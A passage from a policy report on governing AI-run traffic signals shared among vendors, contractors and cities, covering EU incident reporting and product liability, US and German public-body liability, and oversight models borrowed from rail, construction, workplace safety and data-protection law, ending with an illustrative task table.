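If a driver died at one of the degraded junctions, a provider would have to report the death as soon as it established or suspected that its system was a cause. But the signal vendor might suspect only the power cut, and the grid software vendor might suspect only the traffic timings. Butt and colleagues argue that the reporting rule is written for incidents caused by a single system and has no procedure for joint causes.

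The overlap may be smaller than their account suggests, because Article 73 of the AI Act exempts some providers from most of its reporting requirements when they already report under other EU law.

### What the scenario can and cannot establish

Butt and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their test, which is that they designed the scenario to illustrate the framework. The measures apply as planned in that scenario. This shows that the framework is coherent, which is useful in a design, but not that it would work in a control room.

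Butt and colleagues estimate that joint detection would identify the cascade in about 30 minutes, but nobody has measured this. The estimate doesn't account for false alarms, which could be common in a city where traffic, power use and offences all rise on hot afternoons anyway. Operators who receive too many joint alerts may start to ignore them. The framework's costs are also unknown because nobody has implemented it, and Butt and colleagues warn that connecting it to existing vendor systems could be expensive where contracts restrict access.

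Parts of the legal analysis are also out of date, because the paper dates from 1 May 2026, before the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems and the summer's amendment of the AI Act. It gives August 2026 as the likely start of the main high-risk duties, which now begin in December 2027 for systems like these. It also does not cover the draft guidelines' condition that the user of infrastructure AI be a critical entity. In a European version of the cascade, the electricity company might meet that condition while a small traffic authority did not, and then only the electricity company's side would have the high-risk duties.

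The paper also places law enforcement in point 5 of the Act's Annex III instead of point 6, but this matters little to the argument. A larger problem is that Butt and colleagues call the classification of the police cameras contestable in one place but treat all three systems as infrastructure in another. However the cameras are classified, the police could explain how a camera detected an offence but not why the signals had changed.

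Butt and colleagues accept that something lighter might be enough, and mention three options:

- Sector rules could require an operator to notify others before it changes something on which their safety depends.
- Two agencies could agree a protocol for sharing information and coordinating their response.
- NIS2 could require operators to assess risks that arise between organisations as well as within them.

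They argue that none of these options combines everything their framework offers, and that only implementation and comparison could show whether a city needs the combination. The first option seems sufficient for the scenario as written, provided that DEWA must wait for a reply. A single rule protecting the power supply to traffic signals would stop the chain of events at its first step, without 25 measures or a new joint control room.

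An earlier call from PG&E would have given San Francisco up to two more hours to prepare, but notification alone would not have been enough. Waymo's cars could already detect that the signals were dark. The company needed enough staff to respond to the cars, and the city needed a quick way to get cars off particular streets. A protocol could meet both needs by setting a minimum number of remote operators for an outage and a point at which Waymo must withdraw its fleet.

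The SFCTA and its counterpart in neighbouring Contra Costa County are using a federal grant to work on coordination and communication protocols for major emergencies. City supervisors have asked Waymo to take part. If the protocols are voluntary, their value in an emergency will depend on whether Waymo follows them, because the state still holds most of the power to restrict the company's service.

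## Who pays when a shared system causes harm?

Someone injured by an AI system can sue the company that made it, whether or not the city hired that company. *Liability*, the legal obligation to pay for harm, is separate from the duty to oversee. A camera maker may have to pay for harm caused by a faulty detector even if nobody asked it to monitor the detector. A transport agency that neglects its monitoring for a year owes no compensation if nobody gets hurt. The AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no right to compensation.

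That right comes mainly from two other bodies of law. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. *Negligence* requires the injured person to prove that someone who owed them a duty of care was careless and that this caused the harm. Oversight duties still matter because a court deciding whether an agency was careless will ask what the agency should have been checking.

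### The EU's new rules on defective products

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that date by one day, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Older products stay under the old rules. On the forty-junction corridor, the new Directive would cover a replacement camera sold next spring. It would not cover signal software from 2025 unless a later update changed the software so much that it counted as a new product.

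The law now explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs in a roadside cabinet or in the cloud. Both the developer and any company that sells the software under its own name count as manufacturers. If a vendor builds free, non-commercial software into its detector, the vendor is liable for defects in that software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

A city can also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the preamble treats products made for publicly funded services as commercial. So a city like Amsterdam that writes its own AI might have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves the city was careless. Water and electricity are products too, so if a utility's AI added the wrong dose of a treatment chemical, the utility could be liable for the water as a defective product, even if another company had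 written the software.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the drivers who were wrongly given bus-lane tickets in New York would have had no claim under rules like these.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the instructions for installation and maintenance, foreseeable mistakes by users, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the product. A warning in the manual does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If Vendor B's detector fails dangerously when slightly misaligned, the vendor could not defend it just by telling technicians to align it properly.

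A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within its control, as it is when the manufacturer can still send updates. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if it supplied one and the owner never installed it. But the fault in Cubic's camera, which could stop detecting vehicles without switching to its fallback, appears to have been there from the start. In such a case, a city's failure to install the patch would probably not relieve the manufacturer of liability, because someone else's omission does not reduce what it owes the injured person.

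According to the Directive's preamble, companies whose repairs do not substantially modify a product should not be liable under it. If the corridor's contractor retrained vendor B's detector without vendor B's consent, and the change was substantial, the contractor could become liable as a manufacturer when it put the detector back into use. It could then avoid liability only by using one of the general defences or by proving that the defect was in a part the retraining had not affected.

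#### Several manufacturers, one injury

If two manufacturers are liable for the same injury, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built into its product or agreed to have connected to it. Merely making a connection possible or recommending certain brands does not count as agreement.

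This matters on the corridor because the city bought the two products separately. If vendor A approved vendor B's camera for use with its software, vendor A is also liable for defects in the camera. If the city plugged the camera into a standard interface, only vendor B is liable for the camera's defects, though vendor A remains liable for its own software.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is hard for someone who has never seen the software, so a claimant who presents a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, and it must protect trade secrets without simply letting the defendant withhold them.

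Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations, though the defendant can rebut the presumption:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such defects. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

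The signals' classification matters again under the second presumption. The preamble's example is a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. From December 2027, a pedestrian in the large city could cite the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but a pedestrian in the small town, where identical signals may not be high-risk, would have to prove the defect some other way.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive?

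Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Around the start of September, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Germany has since finished. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that parliament had passed the law in the second week of October. The official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian small-business blog. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. The Dutch bill was still before the lower house on 3 September, the date of the government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). At least four countries will therefore be ready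 on time, and others may have finished during the autumn.

Courts generally cannot apply an EU directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline for writing the new directive into national law, a pedestrian suing vendor B there might have to rely on national rules based on the 1985 directive until parliament acts.

National laws may differ only where the Directive allows it. Finland, for example, will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Germany generally lets them use this as a defence. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make it easier to qualify for the presumptions in complex cases. Reed Smith thinks the courts may have to decide whether that wording is permissible.

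### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive does little for someone who claims that an agency or repair firm was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022, then dropped it in February 2025. According to Butt and colleagues, the proposal would have introduced rebuttable presumptions about causation and structured disclosure of evidence.

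Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, in some cases before the injured person sued. If the injured person proved certain kinds of fault, such as failing to monitor the system according to its instructions, the court could have presumed that the fault influenced the AI's output. The injured person would still have had to prove that the output caused the injury.

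The presumption would have added little on the corridor, because anyone with the job sheet and the counts can see that the badly aimed camera produced the zeros. Access to evidence would have helped more, but the most important record belongs to the repair firm, which is neither the provider nor the user.

Butt and colleagues are more concerned with cases where an injured person has to prove causation across three systems run by separate authorities. The presumption would have eased part of that burden. But it linked one party's fault to one AI system's output, so the claimant would still have had to show how the systems affected each other.

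### Suing a public body or its contractor

#### Germany

In Germany, a public body generally pays when someone carrying out a public function negligently breaches a duty owed to the injured person. The rule comes from Article 34 of the constitution and section 839 of the Civil Code. An injured pedestrian would have to show that the corridor's transport agency failed to take reasonable care, for example by having no procedure for checking a detector after a repair.

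The agency may also be liable for the contractor's mistakes. In 2019 the Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which a private company's employees had not fastened a road sign properly while carrying out an authority's traffic order. The court treated the employees as public officials for liability purposes, so the injured party could not claim against them personally. If a court treated the camera technician the same way, the pedestrian would sue the public body, which could then try to recover the money under the maintenance contract.

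In 1986, the same court held an authority liable, without proof of carelessness, after traffic lights showed green to conflicting streams of traffic. The claim relied on a North Rhine-Westphalia state law, so a similar claim might not succeed elsewhere. The decision would also be harder to apply to the corridor, where the lights never conflicted and the crossing time was within the rules.

#### The United States

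American governments were traditionally immune from lawsuits. Most legislatures have given up part of that immunity but usually keep it for *discretionary* decisions, which involve a judgement about policy, such as how to divide green-light time between drivers and pedestrians. Immunity is less likely to cover routine work, such as replacing a broken signal lamp. The details vary by state.

*Weiss v. Fote* (1960) concerned how long traffic lights in Buffalo, New York, gave a junction to clear before the cross traffic got a green. The claimants argued that this interval was too short. New York's highest court would not let a jury overrule the city's traffic planners, because there was no sign that they had prepared the plan carelessly or that it was unreasonable. But the court also held that a city has to keep reviewing such a plan based on how it works in practice.

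The corridor's 20-second minimum would probably be protected if engineers had studied it, but the camera's position would not be, because nobody had decided to point it at grass. The missing kerbside test is harder to classify. A city could argue that maintenance spending is a policy decision, but in New York that argument would be weak unless someone had considered the matter. Under the federal rule, courts ask whether the decision was of a *kind* that could involve policy, which is an easier test for a government to meet.

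A contractor sometimes shares the government's protection. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that a company was not liable for doing what the federal government had validly authorised and directed. Many states have similar rules for contractors that follow a public body's plans. Such rules might protect a technician who mounted the camera exactly as the city's drawing required, but would not protect one who knocked it out of position.

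A careless contractor may owe an injured pedestrian nothing. In *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002), a case about a woman who fell on ice, New York's highest court held that a maintenance contract does not usually make the contractor liable to people who are not parties to it. The contractor can be liable if it creates or worsens a danger, if the injured person relied on its continued work, or if it has completely taken over the owner's duty to keep the place safe.

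The first exception could apply on the corridor if the software had responded to the broken camera by giving every pedestrian the full 32 seconds. Replacing the camera would then have made the crossing more dangerous, because the software accepted the new camera's zeros as genuine and allowed only 20 seconds. If the crossing had stayed at 20 seconds throughout, the contractor could say that it had merely failed to make the crossing safer.

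### Moving the cost with an indemnity

In an *indemnity* clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of another. Suppose the maintenance contract makes the repair firm cover losses caused by its faulty work, and a court orders the city to pay €400,000 to a pedestrian injured because of that work. The city pays the pedestrian, then claims the money from the firm. The clause does not change what the pedestrian has to prove against the city, or give the pedestrian a claim against the firm.

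The city, however, takes the risk that the firm cannot pay. A small repair company with €250,000 of insurance and few assets would leave the city short by about €150,000. A liability cap in a vendor's contract can have a similar effect, because it limits what the city can recover but not what the vendor owes the pedestrian. The Directive prohibits manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people.

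A special rule lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree in advance not to recover the cost of defects from that company. If vendor B made such an agreement with a ten-person company that supplied its detection software, vendor B might have to bear the whole cost of that company's mistake, so it would have a good reason to test the software thoroughly before using it.

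### A pedestrian's claim on the corridor

Suppose a slow walker starts to cross on green, runs out of time and is hit by a car. The driver's insurer is the first source of compensation, since EU law requires motor insurance. The other claims matter if that insurance does not cover everything, or if an insurer pays and then wants to recover the money. The Directive lets an insurer bring the pedestrian's claim if national law or a contract has transferred it to the insurer.

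Assume that vendor B's new camera and vendor A's software are both recent enough to fall under the new rules.

| Defendant | What the pedestrian must show | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor B | The detector or its manual was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Detection log, position of the detection zone, manual | Vendor B and the agency |
| Vendor A | The software should not have accepted a sudden drop to zero as normal, and this caused the injury | Signal timings, earlier counts, alarm settings | The agency, perhaps vendor A |
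| City | Staff were careless, this caused the injury, and no immunity applies | Complaint record, maintenance contract, staffing rota, any study behind the 20 seconds | Switchboard, procurement office and agency |
| Contractor | It owed the pedestrian a duty, and its careless repair caused the injury | Job sheet, any photographs of the repair | Contractor |

Whether the fault caused the injury depends partly on how fast the pedestrian walks. A person who needs 26 seconds to cross would have finished crossing with a 32-second signal but not with a 20-second one. Someone who needs 35 seconds would have been in the road either way, so the fault might have made no difference. The pedestrian also has to show that a working camera would have extended the signal far enough. The logs from before the storm should help to establish this.

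Vendor B will argue that its detector worked and that the technician caused the accident. If the detector was defective, the technician's mistake does not reduce what vendor B owes the pedestrian. The main dispute is whether a detector is defective if it cannot recognise that its zone has moved off the kerb. It is foreseeable that a camera could slip during a repair, which favours the pedestrian, but showing that a better detector was on the market would not be enough to prove a defect.

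The case against vendor A is probably weaker because its software responded correctly to the count it received. Still, a court has to consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, and it is foreseeable that a detector could start reporting zero after a repair.

The city might be easier to sue in negligence, especially after the resident's call complaining about the lights. The record of that call could show that the city knew about the danger or should have investigated. If the city arranged for the two products to be joined into one system for its own use, the pedestrian could also argue that the city was the system's manufacturer.

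The contractor's job sheet connects the repair with the first zero, but the contractor is not a defendant in the product claim. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union left disclosure by third parties to national law, so a court might be able to order vendor B to produce its test results but not order the contractor to produce the job sheet. In the United States, a claimant can generally subpoena documents from someone outside the case.

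Logs can also be deleted long before the deadline to sue. A claimant under the Directive normally has three years from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A pedestrian who spends seven months in hospital and rehabilitation might ask for the detection log after the agency has lawfully deleted it, so a lawyer should ask every organisation as soon as possible to preserve its records.

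### Does liability encourage oversight?

Vendors have the clearest reason to improve their systems, because they can be made to pay for harm even if no one proves they were careless. Programming an alarm to go off when the count at a busy crossing drops to zero would cost little compared with one serious injury.

The rules on control are less helpful when two vendors' products are connected. Approving the connection would make vendor A liable for the camera, so its lawyers may advise it to stay out of the integration, even though a joint test by the two vendors would be one of the best ways to find this kind of fault.

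A repair firm has a similar reason to keep its contract narrow. If it promises to test detection after every replacement, a missed test becomes a breach of contract and perhaps evidence of negligence. The city can overcome the firm's reluctance by paying for the test. An indemnity without the test would only help the city recover money after an accident.

Liability rules give public bodies mixed incentives to keep good records. New York's immunity rule helps protect a city that studies a crossing and records the reasons for its decision. But many American claims about dangerous roads require proof that the city knew, or should have known, about the danger. A well-kept complaints system can supply that proof, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer a poorly kept one.

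Reed Smith recommends both responses. It advises companies to decide who is responsible for safety updates and to keep design and testing records where staff can find them quickly. It also advises them to review their indemnities and insurance. A company could follow only the last piece of advice, though its insurer might object. The insurer of the corridor's repair firm could, for example, require a photograph of the detection zone after every camera replacement.

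## Which arrangements could cover the whole chain?

An insurer that requires a photograph after every camera replacement covers one gap on the corridor. Legislators have dealt with the wider problem in other fields where several companies have long shared responsibility for safety or personal data. Some laws name one responsible body in advance, some make the client appoint a coordinator, and others hold several organisations responsible at once.

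### Railway vehicles: one named body for maintenance

Every railway vehicle in the EU must have an *entity in charge of maintenance* (ECM), named in a register, before anyone uses it on the network. This rule is in *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which covers rail safety. The ECM must ensure that the vehicle is safe to run. It may outsource the repairs, the upkeep of the maintenance instructions and the scheduling of vehicles in and out of service, but it must manage the whole maintenance system itself. Most ECMs hire workshops to do all their repairs, according to the German wagon owners' association VPI (2022).

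*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/779* (2019) requires a workshop that repairs a rail vehicle to give a recorded assurance that it has done the work ordered. The entity in charge of maintenance (ECM) then tells the railway, in a separate notice, that the vehicle is safe to use and whether any restrictions apply. Railways, manufacturers and ECMs must also exchange relevant information about maintenance. An ECM that gives up a vehicle must hand over its documents, and it remains responsible until the register no longer lists it as the vehicle's ECM. If no new ECM takes over, the vehicle's registration is suspended.

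Entities in charge of maintenance (ECMs) for freight wagons need a certificate, as do most companies that maintain other people's vehicles. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the certifying body must visit at least once every 12 months. If that body revokes the certificate, the vehicles lose their registration until another ECM takes over.

On the corridor, a similar rule would require the contractor to confirm, after replacing a camera, that it had fitted and tested the new one. The transport agency would then decide whether the software could rely on the camera again.

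The evidence on results is mixed. CER's *Implementation of the ECM Regulation* (2023), a position paper from a European railway association, concludes that the regime has helped safety and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but gives no accident figures. CER's members also report more paperwork and no fall in costs. The workshop's own office staff often handle a vehicle's return to service, so doing the repair and accepting it are not clearly separated. ECMs also find it hard to monitor outsourced work on components, especially when the workshop subcontracts it further.

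The certification regime was originally meant to develop the maintenance market while keeping safety adequate, not to fix safety failures, according to *Full Impact Assessment* (Holvad and Meneses, 2017), a draft for the EU's rail agency. The draft also found that wagon owners, entities in charge of maintenance (ECMs) and railways were still unclear about who was responsible for what.

The derailment in Switzerland's Gotthard Base Tunnel in August 2023 shows that naming an ECM can leave a lot unsettled. A wheel on a freight wagon broke, which caused about 150 million Swiss francs in damage and closed one of the two tubes for more than a year. Swissinfo's *Gotthard train crash report notes ignored warning signals* says an expert report for prosecutors found that the train had set off eight error messages in the control centre and that nobody recognised the danger. The railway replied that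 the centre monitors whether the track is clear, not whether a train is derailing. Faulty equipment elsewhere had also been triggering error messages on the same screens for weeks. One rail safety expert thought that nobody could have inferred a derailment from the messages.

Switzerland's transport regulator then ordered more frequent wagon inspections and a larger minimum diameter for some wheels. Wagon owners and ECMs appealed. The Federal Administrative Court's *Safety measures on rail freight transport need to be reviewed* (2026) reports that it overturned the orders because they departed from harmonised EU rules that bind Switzerland. The same month, new European recommendations cut the inspection interval from 660,000 kilometres to between 50,000 and 300,000, depending on the type of wheel. Swissinfo's *Europe tightens freight wagon rules after Gotthard rail accident* reports that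 liability was still unresolved three years after the accident. Naming an ECM had settled who must maintain a wagon, but not how often to inspect its wheels or who should pay if one broke.

A city can't take a junction off the network the way a railway can remove a wagon, but it can switch the junction to stored timing plans. Certification would also be expensive for small places. Holvad and Meneses put the average cost at up to €50,000, which is negligible next to the price of a locomotive. At €50,000, the corridor would pay €1,250 for each of its forty junctions, while a town with only four would pay €12,500 for each.

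### Building sites: coordinators whom the client must appoint

Britain's Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 assign the first duties to the client, the person or body that pays for the work. If a project will involve more than one contractor, the client must appoint two coordinators in writing. The *principal designer* plans and coordinates safety before building starts, and the *principal contractor* does so during the work. A business client must also allow enough time and money for the project, and if it fails to appoint the coordinators, it must carry out their duties itself.

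The regulations also provide for later maintenance, alteration or demolition. The principal designer prepares a health and safety file with the information people will need for that work. The client receives the file at the end of the project and must make it available to whoever does the work.

The rule about failing to appoint someone would be the most useful part for the corridor. It would require the city either to name a coordinator for the vendors and the contractor before switching on the signals, or to do the coordinating itself. A file on each junction could include a drawing of every detection zone, and the repair technician would be entitled to see it.

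Under an earlier version of the regulations, in force from 2007 to 2015, a separate adviser called the CDM co-ordinator handled coordination before building began. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that clients often appointed these advisers too late and that many of the advisers had little influence on the design. The 2015 regulations therefore gave the job to a designer with control over the pre-construction phase. Deaths on British building sites have fallen since the first version of the rules took effect in the 1990s, but deaths in other industries have fallen too, so the figures don't show how much the coordinators contributed.

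The main difference is that the principal contractor's job ends when construction finishes, whereas the corridor's fault appeared during routine maintenance and the software may keep changing for years. A city would need a coordinator for as long as the system runs.

### American workplaces: several employers responsible for one hazard

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can penalise several employers for the same hazard. OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) divides them into four roles, and one company can have more than one:

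- A *creating employer* caused the hazard.
- An *exposing employer* has workers who are exposed to it.
- A *correcting employer* is responsible for fixing it, often because it installs or maintains safety equipment.
- A *controlling employer* has general authority over the site, including the power to have hazards corrected.

An inspector first works out an employer's role and then decides whether the employer met the duties of that role. A controlling employer must take reasonable care, but it does not have to inspect as often, or know as much about the trade, as the company it hired.

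Actual control counts for more than job titles. In one of OSHA's examples, a construction manager's contract denies it the right to enforce safety rules but lets it decide the order of work. OSHA can penalise the manager if it refuses to delay a subcontractor until guardrails are in place. A procurement office that could change the maintenance contract would similarly struggle to argue that safety was the transport agency's responsibility.

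The policy is also fair to companies with little power. A firm that damages a guardrail it has no authority to repair can avoid a penalty by keeping people away from it and telling the controlling employer. On the corridor, a technician who could not redraw a detection zone might meet a similar duty by asking the control room to give every pedestrian the full 32 seconds.

In another, less encouraging example, an electrical subcontractor fails to ground an outlet, and the fault is not visible from outside. The general contractor doesn't test the outlet, but it knows that the subcontractor is competent, has asked whether the equipment is safe and has been told that it is. OSHA would not penalise the general contractor. By the same reasoning, a transport agency might have done enough by asking a reliable repair firm whether the new camera worked, even if the camera was still pointing at grass.

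OSHA had used an informal version of the policy since 1994, which caused confusion, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*. The 1999 version has survived repeated court challenges. In the most recent, a federal appeals court upheld penalties against a contractor that had argued that being responsible for its subcontractors would cost too much, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eleventh Circuit Keeps Multi-Employer OSHA Roofing Citation* (2026). These rulings don't show whether the policy prevents injuries.

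It would not transfer directly to a city, because it protects workers, not the public. It also creates no new duties. Inspectors use it to enforce existing safety standards, so a city version would first need a standard requiring someone to test a detector after replacing it.

### Joint controllers: a written division and shared liability

Under Article 26 of the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data must agree who will meet which duties and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they use. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for any part of the harm is liable for all of it, and one that pays can recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

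A similar rule for AI oversight would have made the corridor's vendors and transport agency decide who investigates a count of zero. An injured pedestrian could claim compensation from whichever of them was easiest to sue, so each would have a reason to check that the others were doing their jobs.

But when organisations have unequal power, the stronger one may set the terms without negotiating. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German education company was a joint controller with Facebook because it ran a page there, though the two were not necessarily equally responsible. Facebook then published standard terms for everyone who ran a page, and German regulators found them inadequate. A large AI vendor could likewise impose standard terms on a small town.

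The rule would probably not cover the repair firm either. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a *processor*, with different duties, and a technician who replaces a camera may not handle personal data at all. A city would have to define joint responsibility by who can affect the system's safety rather than by who decides its purpose.

### What a city could adopt without a new law

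A city could use parts of all four regimes in its contracts and internal rules. The most important step is to appoint a *lead overseer*, a named person with power over every contractor. On the corridor this could be a signal engineer at the transport agency. The engineer would need the power to order a test, refuse an update and withhold payment, so the procurement office would have to write those powers into all three contracts. Without them, the engineer would have little more power over the contractors than Britain's old CDM co-ordinators had.

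The lead overseer also needs a written list of who does what. The city could attach the same one-page list to every contract and have each company sign it, so that no contract assigns a vendor work it hasn't agreed to do. A template by Gaube and colleagues could serve as a first draft. For each layer of oversight, it records which signals people watch and how often, who can halt the system, when they should step in, and how the oversight itself might fail. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that filling it in properly takes people who know the job as well as people who know the technology. They tried it only on paper, so their work does not show that dividing duties in writing prevents accidents.

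Shared logs would help more with the misaimed camera than most of the other options. The log needs to show repairs and software versions on the same timeline as pedestrian counts and signal timings. An engineer who saw "camera replaced, 8.40" just above the first pedestrian count of zero would need little else to find the cause. But somebody has to read the log, so the weekly comparison of counts matters just as much.

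Approval before updates is harder to get right. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes approval at five stages of a city AI system's life, from defining the problem to renewing or retiring the system. Each stage has triggers for a pause, such as use beyond the approved purpose or a cluster of complaints that suggests systematic harm. Project staff keep the logs, and a separate department checks the documents. A standing panel with public participation can recommend a pause or a return to the previous version, and a council committee approves changes of scope.

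Mushkani developed the proposal for AI that rates streets or generates pictures of them, where a few weeks' delay does little harm. But a security patch for traffic signals may have to be installed the same day. The corridor's agency could require approval for any update that affects detection or timing, and let vendors install urgent security fixes immediately if they give notice and can restore the old version.

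In a joint stop drill, the agency would switch a few junctions to stored plans early one Sunday, with both vendors and the contractor taking part. The agency would learn things it can't learn from a contract, such as whether the night operator has the right permissions, whether the plans still suit the street and whether anyone answers the vendors' emergency numbers. The San Francisco dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo discovered that last problem during a real emergency. A drill would not have revealed the misaimed camera, because nobody knew that anything needed to be stopped.

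Cities could again borrow from the railways to set up a public register. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Certification of Entities in Charge of Maintenance* describes a database in which the agency publishes these entities' certificates. A city could list who operates and maintains the signals at each junction and when someone last tested the detectors, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Few pedestrians would look it up, though, and a phone number and junction code on the signal pole would probably bring in more useful reports.

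Those reports need a complaint route that binds every agency. Any office that received a complaint would have to pass it to the lead overseer, who would have to reply by a fixed date. Mushkani adds an independent appeal for people who are not satisfied. The complaint route is more valuable than the register or the drills because the resident's call was the only warning on the corridor that did not depend on the camera.

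### Four objections

CER's members doubt that the extra paperwork under the 2019 rules has made railways safer, and a city that required forty sets of forms could easily create the same problem. The best way to avoid this is to concentrate checks on the points where work passes from one organisation to another. The kerbside test and the weekly comparison of counts would both be cheap, and the city could reserve certification and outside audits for systems whose failure would do more damage.

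**Small cities.** A town with one traffic engineer can't have its own lead overseer, review panel and team to test updates. Several towns could share a lead overseer, much as one company can act as ECM for several railways. Each town should keep the power to switch its own signals to stored plans, because the shared overseer may be busy elsewhere when something goes wrong. The arrangement would also fail if the overseer had more junctions than one person could follow.

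Vendors may refuse to share logs or explain updates because they consider them trade secrets. But the lead overseer mostly needs to know how the system behaves, and vendor B can share counts, timings, version numbers and test results without revealing how it trained its detector. If a question is about the model itself, an independent tester could examine it under a confidentiality agreement and report only the result. If a vendor won't share even its counts, the city would have to run a crossing without knowing whether the detector works.

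The most serious objection to sharing a duty is that nobody may carry it out, because each added signature gives people another reason to assume that someone else is checking. The best reply is to name one party for each task and adopt the railway rule on handovers, under which the old party stays responsible until the new one has accepted the job. Joint liability could then give the others a reason to speak up if the named party did nothing. Even so, a list of tasks can only cover dangers that somebody thought of. The Gotthard control centre had a clear job and, by the railway's account, did it while a train was coming apart.

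Mushkani acknowledges that the proposal assumes a city will give oversight a budget and real authority, and that officials could instead follow the procedures without responding to what they find. This problem affects all of these replies.

### The corridor's task table, completed

The table below is an illustration for the invented corridor, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. The transport agency's signal engineer is the lead overseer. The agency answers to the public for the whole system, and the second column shows who, inside or outside the agency, answers to it for each task. Assigning a task in the table doesn't transfer duties that the law places on a provider or deployer.

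| Task | Who answers for it | Who must supply information | When it passes to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and limits | Lead overseer | Vendor A on what the software optimises; vendor B on whom the detector tends to miss | A change would shorten a crossing time: the head of the agency decides |
| Watching performance | Lead overseer | Vendor B sends daily counts; contractor reports every repair | A count falls by more than half from its usual level: contractor tests the detector within a day |
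| Overriding or stopping | Control room operator | Anyone who sees a danger | No operator is on duty: contractor's on-call technician takes over |
| Approving updates | Lead overseer | Vendors give notice, test results and a way back to the old version | An update affects both products: vendor A runs a joint test before the overseer decides |
| Maintaining sensors | Contractor | Vendor B supplies the zone drawing and test method; agency supplies the usual counts | A detector fails its kerbside test twice: vendor B investigates |
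| Keeping logs | Transport agency's records officer | Vendors and contractor, including job sheets | Someone is seriously hurt: the city's legal office preserves everything |
| Reporting incidents | Control room manager | Police, vendors and contractor | The AI may have contributed: the provider investigates and makes its own legal report |
| Answering residents | Transport agency's complaints officer | Switchboard, lead overseer and companies | The resident disputes the answer: an independent reviewer takes the case |

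Each handover takes effect only when the person receiving the task confirms it. After any repair, the software gives every pedestrian the full 32 seconds until the lead overseer accepts the detector's test result.

Suppose the storm breaks the camera again. The technician fits a new one the next morning, reports it, and stands at the kerb to test it, but the count stays at zero. The technician compares the picture with vendor B's drawing, sees that the zone covers the grass, and moves the camera. Throughout, slower walkers have had enough time to cross, and drivers have lost at most 12 seconds of green per cycle.

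Suppose the technician is in a hurry and reports a test that never took place. The lead overseer accepts the result, and the crossing goes back to using 20 seconds whenever the camera detects nobody. The next day's count is zero instead of the usual few hundred, which triggers a second test. If the overseer is on holiday without cover, the resident's complaint still reaches the agency with the junction code attached. Pedestrians would be at risk for a day or more, but not indefinitely.

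A smaller error could get through. If the zone covered two-thirds of the kerb, it would pass the test with a technician standing in the middle, and a count that fell by a third would not trigger the alert. A lower threshold would catch the error but would also send technicians out on many rainy days. At a crossing that few people use, a day without pedestrians may be normal.

The table would also miss a detector that has never recognised wheelchair users reliably, because its count wouldn't fall after a repair and it would pass every test done by a technician on foot. Finding that fault would take a test with wheelchair users before the signals went live, and the city would have to add that test to the purchase contract.

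The table does not bind organisations the city has not hired, such as a power company or a taxi fleet, so Butt and colleagues propose a separate layer for systems that affect one another. It also leaves in place the 32-second limit, which is too short for some walkers.
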